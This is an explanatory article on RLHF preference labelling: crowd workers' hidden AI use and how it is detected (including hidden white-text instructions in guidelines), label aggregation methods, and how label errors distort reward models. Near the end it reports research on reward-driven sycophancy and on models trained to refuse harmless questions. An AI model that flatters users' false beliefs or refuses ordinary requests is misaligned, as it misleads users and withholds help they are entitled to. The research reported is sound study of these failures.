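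General AI detectors did badly on such texts. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own detector on ChatGPT's summaries and on ones that people had written for an earlier study. It classed 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-written, and gave 15 (33%) a probability of at least 98%. The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting, and the detector classed all five as human.

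The sample was small, and the margin of error for the lower figure runs from 20% to 45%. Summarising abstracts is also dull for people and easy for chatbots, so the rate may be lower for other tasks.

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested ways to discourage workers from using AI. They divided 720 workers on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, among nine versions of a task that involved summarising an abstract. Estimated AI use fell from 27.6% with no restrictions to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image, which prevented copying. Asking for a summary "in your own words" made little difference.

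Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI wasn't reliable. Of 31 workers whose summaries showed strong signs of AI use, such as text copied from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it. Blocking copy and paste can also remove evidence, because pasting is one of the signs researchers look for.

More recent figures vary widely because researchers are measuring different things:

| Evidence | Finding | What it counts |
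|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers, August 2025 to March 2026 | 44% | Researchers who had noticed AI use in written answers they collected |
| Prolific's study of ten platforms, 2026 | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, 1% or less elsewhere | Survey responses from suspected automated agents |
| Separate study of seven platforms | 6–41% | Participants who failed tests for AI |

The first row comes from *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026). The 44% is a share of 100 experienced researchers, not of answers, and it includes only what they noticed. Of those 44 researchers, 28 had relied on writing style, 28 on unusually fast completion, and only five on detection software. Thirteen took no action against the workers. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

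Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for software that completes whole surveys on its own. They found that its answers were more like those of scripted bots than of chatbots, and that differences between platforms in the quality of human responses mattered several times more than AI use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and that outside researchers can't test its detector. The detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but a 2% false-alarm rate could have gone unnoticed with so few people.

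*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives the much higher range. In-person participants also failed its tests 2.4% of the time, so false alarms explain only a small part of a 41% failure rate. The two studies used different tests and samples, and neither included labellers under contract to an AI company. A labeller who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and retypes it may also pass tests designed to detect automated software.

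The newest evidence on contractors comes from Cox's interviews. Two of the three interviewees working on OpenAI projects said that companies had removed contractors for using AI, and one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. This suggests that AI use is common, but doesn't show how common. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of the work.

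An internal document bars reviewers on these projects from using AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very quick work, and must judge the overall pattern. They are not allowed to tell labellers why they suspect AI, since that would help people hide it, but this also leaves a labeller who wrote the text without AI no specific accusation to answer. Some of these projects have more than 10,000 contractors. If all of them were honest and reviewers wrongly suspected 2%, more than 200 people would be under suspicion. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, says it removes experts as soon as it confirms that they used AI.

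### Finding AI use in a comparison

When labellers only click on the better of two answers, they leave no writing whose style might show that they used a language model. One way to catch them is to hide text in the guidelines. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had labellers choose between AI-written research plans. After catching someone using a language model in the pilot, the researchers added instructions to the guidelines in white text. A labeller wouldn't see them, but a chatbot would if the labeller pasted in the whole document. This method misses anyone who types out the question or copies only a part without the hidden text.

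*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking at the pattern of labellers' choices. The company first has an AI model label the same items, then checks whether two labellers' choices are still related after taking the AI's labels into account.

For example, the company can look only at the comparisons where the AI chose answer A. Two labellers who read carefully will both reject A on some of the same items because they have noticed the same faults, while two who copied the AI will choose A every time, so their choices provide no further information about the items. This method doesn't need correct answers, but it works less well if labellers use a model whose choices the company can't reproduce. It can also reward a shared human bias, since two people who both favour long answers will disagree with the AI on the same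 items.

### Why it matters who made the label

AI use doesn't always make an answer worse. In the Prolific experiment, AI-written summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for human ones. Directly asking people not to use AI seemed to make the remaining human summaries slightly worse. If a company only wants accurate summaries, a labeller with a chatbot may be a good choice.

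But companies often pay for human data because they want something a model doesn't already provide. The AI-written summaries were much more alike than the human ones, so buying more of them would add less variety. A company that wants a model's answers can get them directly for far less than a professional's hourly rate. And if a labeller uses a chatbot to choose between two answers, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences from data labelled as human judgement.

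Copied labels can also make AI judges look better than they are. Suppose an AI judge agrees with people on 70% of comparisons, but labellers copied 30% of the "human" labels from the same model. The measured agreement would be 79% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100%). A company might then replace its labellers with the AI judge based on a score inflated by comparing the model with itself.

### Problems that grow with the workforce

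Standards can drift as labellers get tired or learn from each other. If the whole team becomes stricter together, agreement stays high and easy gold items don't reveal the change. To detect this, a company can compare the same two sources of answers over time, as OpenAI did, or have labellers judge a set of old answers again. If labellers accepted 70% of them in January and only 55% in June under the same instructions, their standards have changed.

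A large workforce also needs many reviewers, who may disagree as much as the labellers. Zhang, Mille and colleagues gave their trial to three researchers in the field. No two of them had a Cohen's kappa above 0.268, while the best-matched pair of screened workers reached 0.55. If reviewers differ that much, a labeller's record depends partly on who reviews the work. Companies can measure reviewer disagreement by sending some items to two reviewers without telling either.

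Eckman and colleagues recommend letting instructions evolve, encouraging labellers to point out ambiguities early, and monitoring agreement as the work proceeds. This advice is good but easier to follow with 40 people in one chat room than with 10,000 across several vendors, where some labellers will keep using the old rules for days after a change. If the change reverses the answers to two of 20 gold items, a labeller who is normally 90% accurate but missed the message has a 23% chance of failing, the same as if the answer key had two errors. The training data will also contain opposite labels for similar answers. Recording the version of the instructions with every label at least lets the company find these conflicts later.

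Paying per task rewards speed. At $1 a task, a labeller who takes five minutes per task earns $12 an hour, and one who takes two minutes earns $30. If rushing cuts the faster labeller's accuracy from 90% to 80%, they still have a 63% chance of passing the 20-item gold check. Hourly pay doesn't necessarily solve this. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors, reports that platforms reduce pay when a task runs over time.

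Other payment rules can also reward questions that are broken rather than hard, as can happen with coding tasks. For example, the labeller in Reboot earned nothing for a question that the model answered correctly too quickly.

Checks can also remove people for holding minority views. Suppose five of 20 gold items ask whether a joke about religion is acceptable, and the answer key follows the majority. A labeller who disagrees with the majority on those five and gets the other 15 right scores 75% and fails. Eckman and colleagues give the example of anti-gay posts that a straight majority may rate as safe. A company that removes labellers for low agreement could lose the people most likely to recognise such harm.

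Companies can reduce this risk by using only questions with verifiable answers as gold items. They can also check where a labeller's disagreements occur before removing them for low agreement. A careless labeller will make mistakes on medicine doses and arithmetic as well as on jokes, whereas someone with an unusual view of religion will probably get the doses right.

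## Combining several labels for the same item

When several people compare the same two answers, the developer has to turn their choices into something a model can train on. Suppose three labellers say answer A is slightly better and two say answer B is much better. The outcome depends on the method:

| Method | Result for this comparison |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins, 3 to 2 |
| Averaging, with "slightly" worth 1 and "much" worth 3 | B wins, because the two strong preferences add up to more than the three slight ones |
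| Discarding split items | The comparison leaves the dataset |
| Weighting by reliability | A or B, depending on who has made fewer mistakes elsewhere |
| Sending it to an expert | The expert's choice |
| Soft label | 60% for A and 40% for B |

### Majority vote and shared errors

Suppose three labellers are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 42.2% of items (0.75³), and exactly two are right on another 42.2% (3 × 0.75² × 0.25). The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time. Five labellers would raise this to 90% and nine to 95%.

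Majority voting lowers accuracy when most labellers are wrong. If a confident tone fools 60% of labellers on some type of question, a majority vote of three is right only 35% of the time, compared with 40% for one labeller.

Shared mistakes also reduce the gain. In this table, each labeller is still right 75% of the time overall, but on some items everyone makes the same mistake:

| Items on which everyone makes the same mistake | Vote of three is right | Vote of nine is right |
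|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 95% |
| 10% | 83% | 89% |
| 20% | 79% | 80% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% |

Averaging has the same weakness. It can cancel out errors in opposite directions, but not a bias that labellers share, such as a preference for long answers. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, describe a 1907 article about 787 people who guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight, because high and low guesses cancelled out.

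*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that combining three labels by vote raised agreement from 72% to 77% in OpenAI's summarisation project. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

### Discarding split items or asking an expert

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having three labellers judge each comparison and discarding any comparison with less than 70% agreement. When three people choose between two answers, a 2–1 split is only 67% agreement, so this rule keeps only unanimous comparisons. With the independent labellers described above, who are each right 75% of the time, it would discard 56% of comparisons. The remaining comparisons would be labelled correctly 96% of the time, but each would require almost seven individual labels on average, counting those discarded.

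The discarded comparisons may also be useful. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation data. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a balanced range and one was random. The model trained on the balanced range was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. In one comparison, labellers had split 11 to 11 over two summaries about a road trip, so a vote could only have picked a winner by chance.

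When tested against experts' ratings of other summaries, the high-agreement model was better at judging factual consistency, while the balanced one was better at judging structure and relevance. This suggests that developers shouldn't keep only easy comparisons. But a random sample, which should also have contained a range of agreement, did less well than the balanced set, so some of the difference may be chance.

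An expert can instead decide the items on which labellers disagree. Suppose two labellers, each right 75% of the time, judge every comparison, and an expert who is right 95% of the time settles their disagreements. The expert would see 37.5% of the comparisons, and the final labels would be right 92% of the time. Most of the remaining errors would be comparisons that both labellers got wrong, which the expert never sees. On questions of taste, the expert's judgement is mostly one more opinion.

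### The Dawid–Skene method

A vote counts careful and careless labellers equally. To weight them, a developer needs to know how often each one is right, which normally requires an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without one. They were working on patient records, which can contain errors even when nobody has the true answer. The method has four steps:

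1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and work out each labeller's error rates, such as how often they say B when the answer is A.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing. An item that is 80% likely to be A now counts as 0.8 of an A and 0.2 of a B.

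The calculation in step 3 is:

$$P(\text{true label} = t \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

Here π<sub>t</sub> is how common label *t* is, *y<sub>j</sub>* is labeller *j*'s vote, and *C* is the probability that labeller *j* votes *y<sub>j</sub>* when the true label is *t*.

Suppose a labeller who is right 90% of the time says A, and two who are right 60% of the time say B. Suppose also that A and B are equally common and that the labellers' errors are independent. If A is correct, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is correct is therefore 0.144 / 0.180, or 80%, although most of the labellers chose B. It would take six of the weaker labellers to outweigh the stronger one.

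The next example shows how the method finds the stronger labeller. Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben and Cal are each right 70% of the time, but the developer doesn't know this. On 1,000 comparisons, we expect all three to agree on 450, Ana to be outvoted on 130, and Ben and Cal to be outvoted on 210 each.

| Round | Ana's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Cal's | Chance that Ana is right when outvoted |
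|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| 2 | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| 7 | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 70% | 62% |

The method works because Ana agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, while they agree with each other only 58% of the time. If errors are independent, the best explanation is that Ana is more accurate. The method takes seven rounds to overturn the vote in her favour, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the procedure as "slow but sure". The final labels are right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the vote. Ana's labels alone would have been as accurate, but the developer needed the method to learn that she was the one to trust.

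Dawid–Skene can improve only slightly on majority voting with real data. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) trained image classifiers on labels from about nine people per picture. They scored the classifiers on a measure that penalises both missed objects and false detections. The classifier scored 0.433 when trained on majority votes and 0.512 when trained on the correct labels. With Dawid–Skene it scored 0.447, closing less than a fifth of that gap.

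The method also fails if errors aren't independent. If Ben and Cal both always choose the longer answer, the method will rate Ana as the weak labeller.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang, Zong and colleagues (ICML 2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid–Skene to comparisons of chatbot answers. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates whether each comparison's true label is A, B or a tie, and drops the ties. It then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable labellers agree.

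The second step has a limited effect because no setting can reduce a comparison's weight below 0.5. With five equally reliable labellers and the standard form of the scaling function, a 5–0 vote has a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. RGPO has a larger effect by dropping comparisons. In MultiPref, which has four labels per comparison, it classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every labeller counted equally.

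The researchers tested RGPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods, which train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They measured how often the resulting models beat older versions of GPT-4, according to an AI judge. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO on MultiPref:

| Training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
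|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 35.6% |
| DPO without the comparisons labellers felt least sure about | 45.2% | 36.1% |
| DPO with RGPO | 46.6% | 38.3% |

Simply removing the least confident comparisons produced about half of the gain on Arena-Hard but much less on AlpacaEval 2. With a different base model, Qwen2.5, and DPO on MultiPref, RGPO lowered the Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%.

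The results on HelpSteer2 are harder to interpret because the dataset doesn't identify its labellers. Huang and colleagues treated the first label in every record as the work of one labeller, the second as the work of another, and so on. They found consistent differences between the positions and took these as evidence that the approach works. But NVIDIA added extra labellers after large disagreements, so a low reliability score for a later position could reflect a larger share of difficult items rather than less reliable labellers.

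Huang and colleagues also write that their scores don't unfairly penalise people who label many ambiguous comparisons. But Dawid–Skene assumes a labeller's error rates are the same for every item, so someone given harder items may well look less reliable. The tests of RGPO covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, so its effect on larger ones is unknown.

### What reliability weighting does to a consistent minority

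Dawid–Skene assumes that each item has one true label and estimates labellers' error rates against it. If labellers have different preferences, an item may have no single true label, and the method counts the minority's preferences as mistakes.

Suppose ten labellers judge equal numbers of answers about medicine doses and jokes about religion. They all get the doses right. On the jokes, seven always prefer the answer with the joke and three always prefer the one without. The majority favours the joke every time, so the method scores the seven as always right and the three as right half the time. Being right half the time is no better than guessing, so the method gives the three labellers' votes no weight, even on doses. If jokes made up more than half of the work, the method would count a vote from any of the three for answer A as evidence for answer B.

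RGPO's consistency step would then understate the disagreement. With reliability scores of 1 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority, seven votes to three would count as 82% to 18%. Training would therefore push harder towards the majority's choice than if every vote counted equally.

Huang and colleagues write that their "latent true preference" is a statistical summary and isn't meant to force one objectively correct answer, but each comparison they keep still has a single winner. *RE-PO* (2025), which also estimates each labeller's reliability, explicitly treats disagreement over values as equivalent to noise for any algorithm that learns a single preference. On MultiPref, its method raised a Llama 3 model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.7% to 41.1%, but this average doesn't show whether people with minority views liked the new answers.

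A developer could at least protect the minority's votes on medicine by estimating reliability separately for doses and jokes.

### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the split of votes. If *q* is the share of labellers who chose A, the reward model's loss becomes:

$$\text{loss} = -q\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-q)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

With a 70–30 split, this loss is smallest when A's score is 0.85 higher than B's, where the model predicts that 70% of people will choose A. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

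A few votes give a poor estimate of how divided labellers are. If 70% of all potential labellers prefer A, three chosen at random will be unanimous 37% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest getting more information from each labeller by telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. This only helps if labellers can judge what other people would choose.

Majority votes and soft labels each seem to have advantages. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model both ways and tested it on RewardBench and on PPE-P, which uses people's preferences. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

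| Training data and test | Accuracy, soft labels | Accuracy, majority vote | Brier score, soft labels | Brier score, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Soft labels did better in three of the four cases. On PPE-P, the models trained on majority votes were so overconfident that their probabilities were worse than predicting 50% every time. One of the soft-label models had the same problem, though less severely.

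A reward model trained on every labeller's vote may still fail to distinguish disputed comparisons from agreed ones. In a study of why labellers disagree, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each person's label separately, which amounts to using soft labels. The gap between the two responses' scores was about as wide on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Fang and colleagues found that soft labels made the gaps smaller overall, which is compatible with Zhang's result if the gaps on agreed pairs shrank too.

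### Variance-aware reward modelling

An ordinary reward model can represent a 60–40 split only by giving the two answers similar scores, whether both are dull or both divide people. Like Zhang and colleagues, Fang and colleagues therefore have the model predict an average score *r* and a spread *s* for each answer:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

The standard normal cumulative distribution function, Φ, turns the result into a probability. But comparisons alone can't determine the spread, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predictions unchanged.

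Fang and colleagues solve this with two "anchors", for which labellers judge whether each answer by itself clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 16% chance of clearing the high one, its average is 0 and its spread is 1. With chances of 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the spread is 2, so the answer is more divisive.

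With anchors, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench rose to 78–82% after training on MultiPref and 80–84% after training on HelpSteer3. With a spread but no anchors, it reached 73% and 79%, respectively. The gains were less consistent on PPE-P, where one anchored version trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% for ordinary soft labels.

The anchors came from AI models, either an existing reward model or a DeepSeek model used as a judge. The comparison models didn't have these anchors, so the improvement may come partly from learning a stronger model's ratings. A fairer test would give the ordinary reward model the same AI scores. The spread may also reflect the AI's scoring as much as disagreement among people.

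The researchers also used the reward models to train a small language model. Its performance fell quickly with reward models based on majority votes or unanchored spreads, but stayed strong with those based on anchored spreads. When choosing among several answers, they got better results by penalising a wide spread, which favours answers that fewer people would dislike. They scored these results with another reward model, so we don't yet know whether people would agree.

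A normal distribution has a single peak, so even an accurate spread doesn't show whether opinions split into two groups. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that predicts the probability of every score on a scale, so its prediction can have one peak at "bad" and another at "good".

### One label on many items or several on few

With a budget of 30,000 labels, a developer could label 30,000 comparisons once or 10,000 comparisons three times. If labellers are right 75% of the time, the first option gives 22,500 correct labels and 7,500 wrong ones. The second gives about 8,400 correct and 1,600 wrong after a majority vote. The first dataset covers more prompts, but a larger share of its labels are wrong.

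Khetan and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, one label per item is best when the budget is large and labellers are right at least 82.5% of the time. Ordinary Dawid–Skene can't rate labellers from single labels, because its initial "majority vote" is just each person's own choice and everyone appears perfect. Their method instead trains a model on the labels and checks how often each labeller disagrees with its predictions. In their image experiments, single labels worked best even when labellers were less accurate than the threshold. With ordinary Dawid–Skene and very poor labellers, however, going from one label per image to five improved the results.

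*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses a model to find mistakes among single labels, this time in preference data. The method can reliably correct a reversed label only when one answer is much better than the other. Close comparisons, where mistakes are most likely, are the hardest to correct.

Other results on whether to repeat labels or label more items depend on the quality of the labels and their purpose. *Quantity vs Quality* (2022) found that repeating labels became more worthwhile as errors became more common. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading labels over more items worked better in all 15 budgets it simulated, but it used emotion labels and aimed to predict how a panel would vote.

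A developer can also decide item by item how many labels to collect. In *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024), the researchers requested more labels for an image only until they were confident of the answer. With accurate simulated labellers, they could label about 50% more images for the same budget.

None of these experiments settles whether it is better to train a reward model on more comparisons or on repeated labels for the same ones. Sun and colleagues came closer by training reward models on 5,000 to 40,000 labels with error rates from 5% to 38%, but they simulated the labels and labelled each comparison only once.

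A developer could use MultiPref to compare single and repeated labelling directly. They could train one reward model on a single label for each of 10,000 comparisons and another on all four labels for 2,500, then test both on the same held-out comparisons. Until someone does this, labelling most comparisons once and a small random share several times seems a sensible compromise, because it covers many prompts and still lets the developer measure how often labellers disagree.

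## How labelling errors change reward models and the models trained on them

Combining several labels removes only some errors. The effect of the rest on a model depends on how common they are and, even more, on whether they favour a particular kind of answer.

### Random errors shrink the score gap

Suppose a share *p* of careful labellers would prefer answer A to answer B, and slips such as clicking the wrong button reverse a share *e* of all labels. A recorded vote for A is then either a preference for A that survived or a preference for B that a slip reversed:

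$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e$$

If *p* is 80% and *e* is 20%, the observed rate is 68%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap that fits a preference rate *r* is log(*r* / (1 − *r*)), so the errors reduce the gap from 1.39 to 0.75. Answer A still gets the higher score, as it does at any error rate below 50%. At 50%, the two answers get equal scores, and above that the order reverses.

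Random errors don't shrink all gaps equally:

| True preference for A | True score gap | Observed preference with 20% flipped | Observed score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Labelling errors distort clear preferences most. Even if everyone preferred A, the reward gap between A and the alternative could not exceed 1.39. A reward model trained on these labels would therefore underestimate the difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one far more than the difference between two decent poems.

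A developer also needs enough labels to detect the order. Flipping labels at an error rate of *e* multiplies the gap between the observed rate and 50% by 1 − 2*e*, while chance variation falls only with the square root of the number of labels. To be as sure of the order as with error-free labels, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate, 2.8 times at 20%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

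### Experiments that flipped labels on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the damage from labelling errors using simulated labellers. A 770-million-parameter model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers paired them up. An 11-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers treated these choices as correct, then added errors at rates from 5% to 50%. They trained the smaller model on these labels with DPO and measured how often its new answers beat its old ones.

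On both summaries and chatbot conversations, additional errors did more damage as the error rate rose. Another ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. This fits the calculation above, in which going from 10% to 20% errors nearly doubles the labels needed, and going from 30% to 40% quadruples them. Training still improved the model with 45% of labels wrong, but made it worse at 50%.

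Gao and colleagues also tried errors that fell mostly on close comparisons, and found that they did about as much harm as random flips at the same overall rate. These errors were easier to remove. Keeping only comparisons with a large score gap improved the results, even though it discarded more than half of the data. This filter did not help with purely random flips, which are as common among clear comparisons as among close ones. But the filter used the same large reward model that had supplied the correct labels. A real developer has no such model, so filtering would probably help less in practice.

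In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in Anthropic's public dataset and examined the reward models themselves. Flipping 16% of labels halved the average score gap for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion required 33%. The formula predicts that the gap will halve at about 22% for a comparison with a true preference rate of 80%, so these results are in the expected range.

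A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful, since developers can compensate by weakening the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Wu therefore also tested whether the reward models could still pick good answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on flipped labels picked the answer it scored highest, and the reward model trained on the original labels then scored that answer. The benefit of picking answers this way shrank as the error rate rose and disappeared at 50%.

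Wu's most surprising result was that flipping the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's ability to tell answers apart, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. One would expect the opposite, because reversing a close comparison should change little. Gao and colleagues found no such difference. The result may depend on how Wu measured the gaps, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

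Labels can also flip without any mistake by the labeller. Wu asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They did not report the switch in 91% of these cases, and many wrote reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. If faulty software recorded the wrong choice, labellers would probably not notice it on a review page. Wu also cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with AI-written ratings. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. It was found only when someone inspected the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

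### Errors that favour one kind of answer

Suppose 60% of careful readers would prefer a short answer to a longer one, which corresponds to a score 0.41 higher for the short answer. If labellers' liking for length adds 0.8 to the longer answer's score, the longer answer scores 0.39 higher, and only 40% of labellers choose the short one. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of that 40% more precise, so the reward model more reliably ranks the longer answer higher.

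Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They used Llama models with 7 billion parameters and three datasets, of which only WebGPT had human labels. They sorted answers into groups of similar length, then measured how much scores had risen within each group. They also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length.

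| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | People | Votes on a question-and-answer website | Generated automatically |
| Comparisons the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the score increase not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
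| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In WebGPT, labellers chose the longer answer only slightly more often, but training amplified this small bias. Answers became more than twice as long, and length explained almost all of the increase in their scores.

Singhal and colleagues traced this to the reward model. It learned very little from most comparisons, and the longer answer had won most of the few that it learned to predict confidently. Its confident errors also usually favoured the longer answer.

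Some preference for length is reasonable, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. The AI judges that decided the win rates may also have preferred longer answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward had a win rate of 56%, while picking the longest of eight answers gave 48%, even though those answers were longer on average.

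Removing the length bias from the data worked on only one dataset. The researchers dropped comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this produced shorter answers that beat those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length.

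### How reinforcement learning magnifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a mathematical account of this process for another bias, agreement with a user's false belief. If training works perfectly, the probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

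Here β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with a user's mistake, and those answers score 0.5 higher than the rest because labellers like agreement. Training on these same scores raises the share of agreeing answers to 41% with β at 1, 76% with β at 0.25, and 98% with β at 0.1.

A bias can remain hidden while training is weak. Suppose instead that every answer correcting the mistake scores 1, while 95% of the answers agreeing with it score 0 and 5% score 5, perhaps because they are unusually charming. Agreeing answers score lower on average (0.25), and light training, with β at 4, reduces their share from 30% to 27%. With β at 1, their share rises to 57%, because stronger training heavily favours the few answers that score 5. A developer who checked only the lightly trained model would conclude that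 training had reduced the problem.

The effect is small if the starting model almost never agrees with false claims, because there is little agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and it fixes only a bias the developer already knows about. In their experiments, reward models often gave higher scores to agreement, and the trained models' behaviour shifted in every configuration.

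A reward model can learn the wrong rule even from correct labels. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data that gives high scores for refusing harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. Language models trained to put harmlessness first learned to refuse these questions. Anthropic's labellers had mostly compared answers in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, where refusing is often right, and the reward model seems to have learned that refusing is good in general. A different reward model penalised the same refusals, which revealed the problem.

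### Finding and correcting doubtful comparisons

A developer who can't relabel everything can look for labels that don't fit the rest. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 comparisons, changing only the order of the data. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the comparisons, meaning that the models scored the rejected answer higher on average, even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

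The averages predicted well whether another judge would agree with the label. The researchers had GPT-4 label the comparisons they had held back, and it agreed with the original labels on 96% of the 500 with the highest averages, 54% of those near zero and 16% of the 500 with the lowest.

Wang and colleagues then split the training data into ten equal groups, ordered by average score gap, and trained a new reward model on each:

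| Comparisons, from lowest average to highest | Reward model trained only on them |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than guessing |
| Next 20% | About the same as guessing |
| Remaining 60% | Clearly better than guessing, though the top tenth was not the best |

Comparisons near zero often offered no real choice. In one, a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers only asked what kind of running or programme the user had in mind. Very clear comparisons were also a problem because the reward model could get them right by learning superficial patterns.

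Reversing the labels in the lowest 20% made that data useful for training instead of harmful. Correcting or softening doubtful labels across the whole dataset made reinforcement learning more stable. GPT-4 judged the resulting language models much better at handling harmful requests but only somewhat more helpful.

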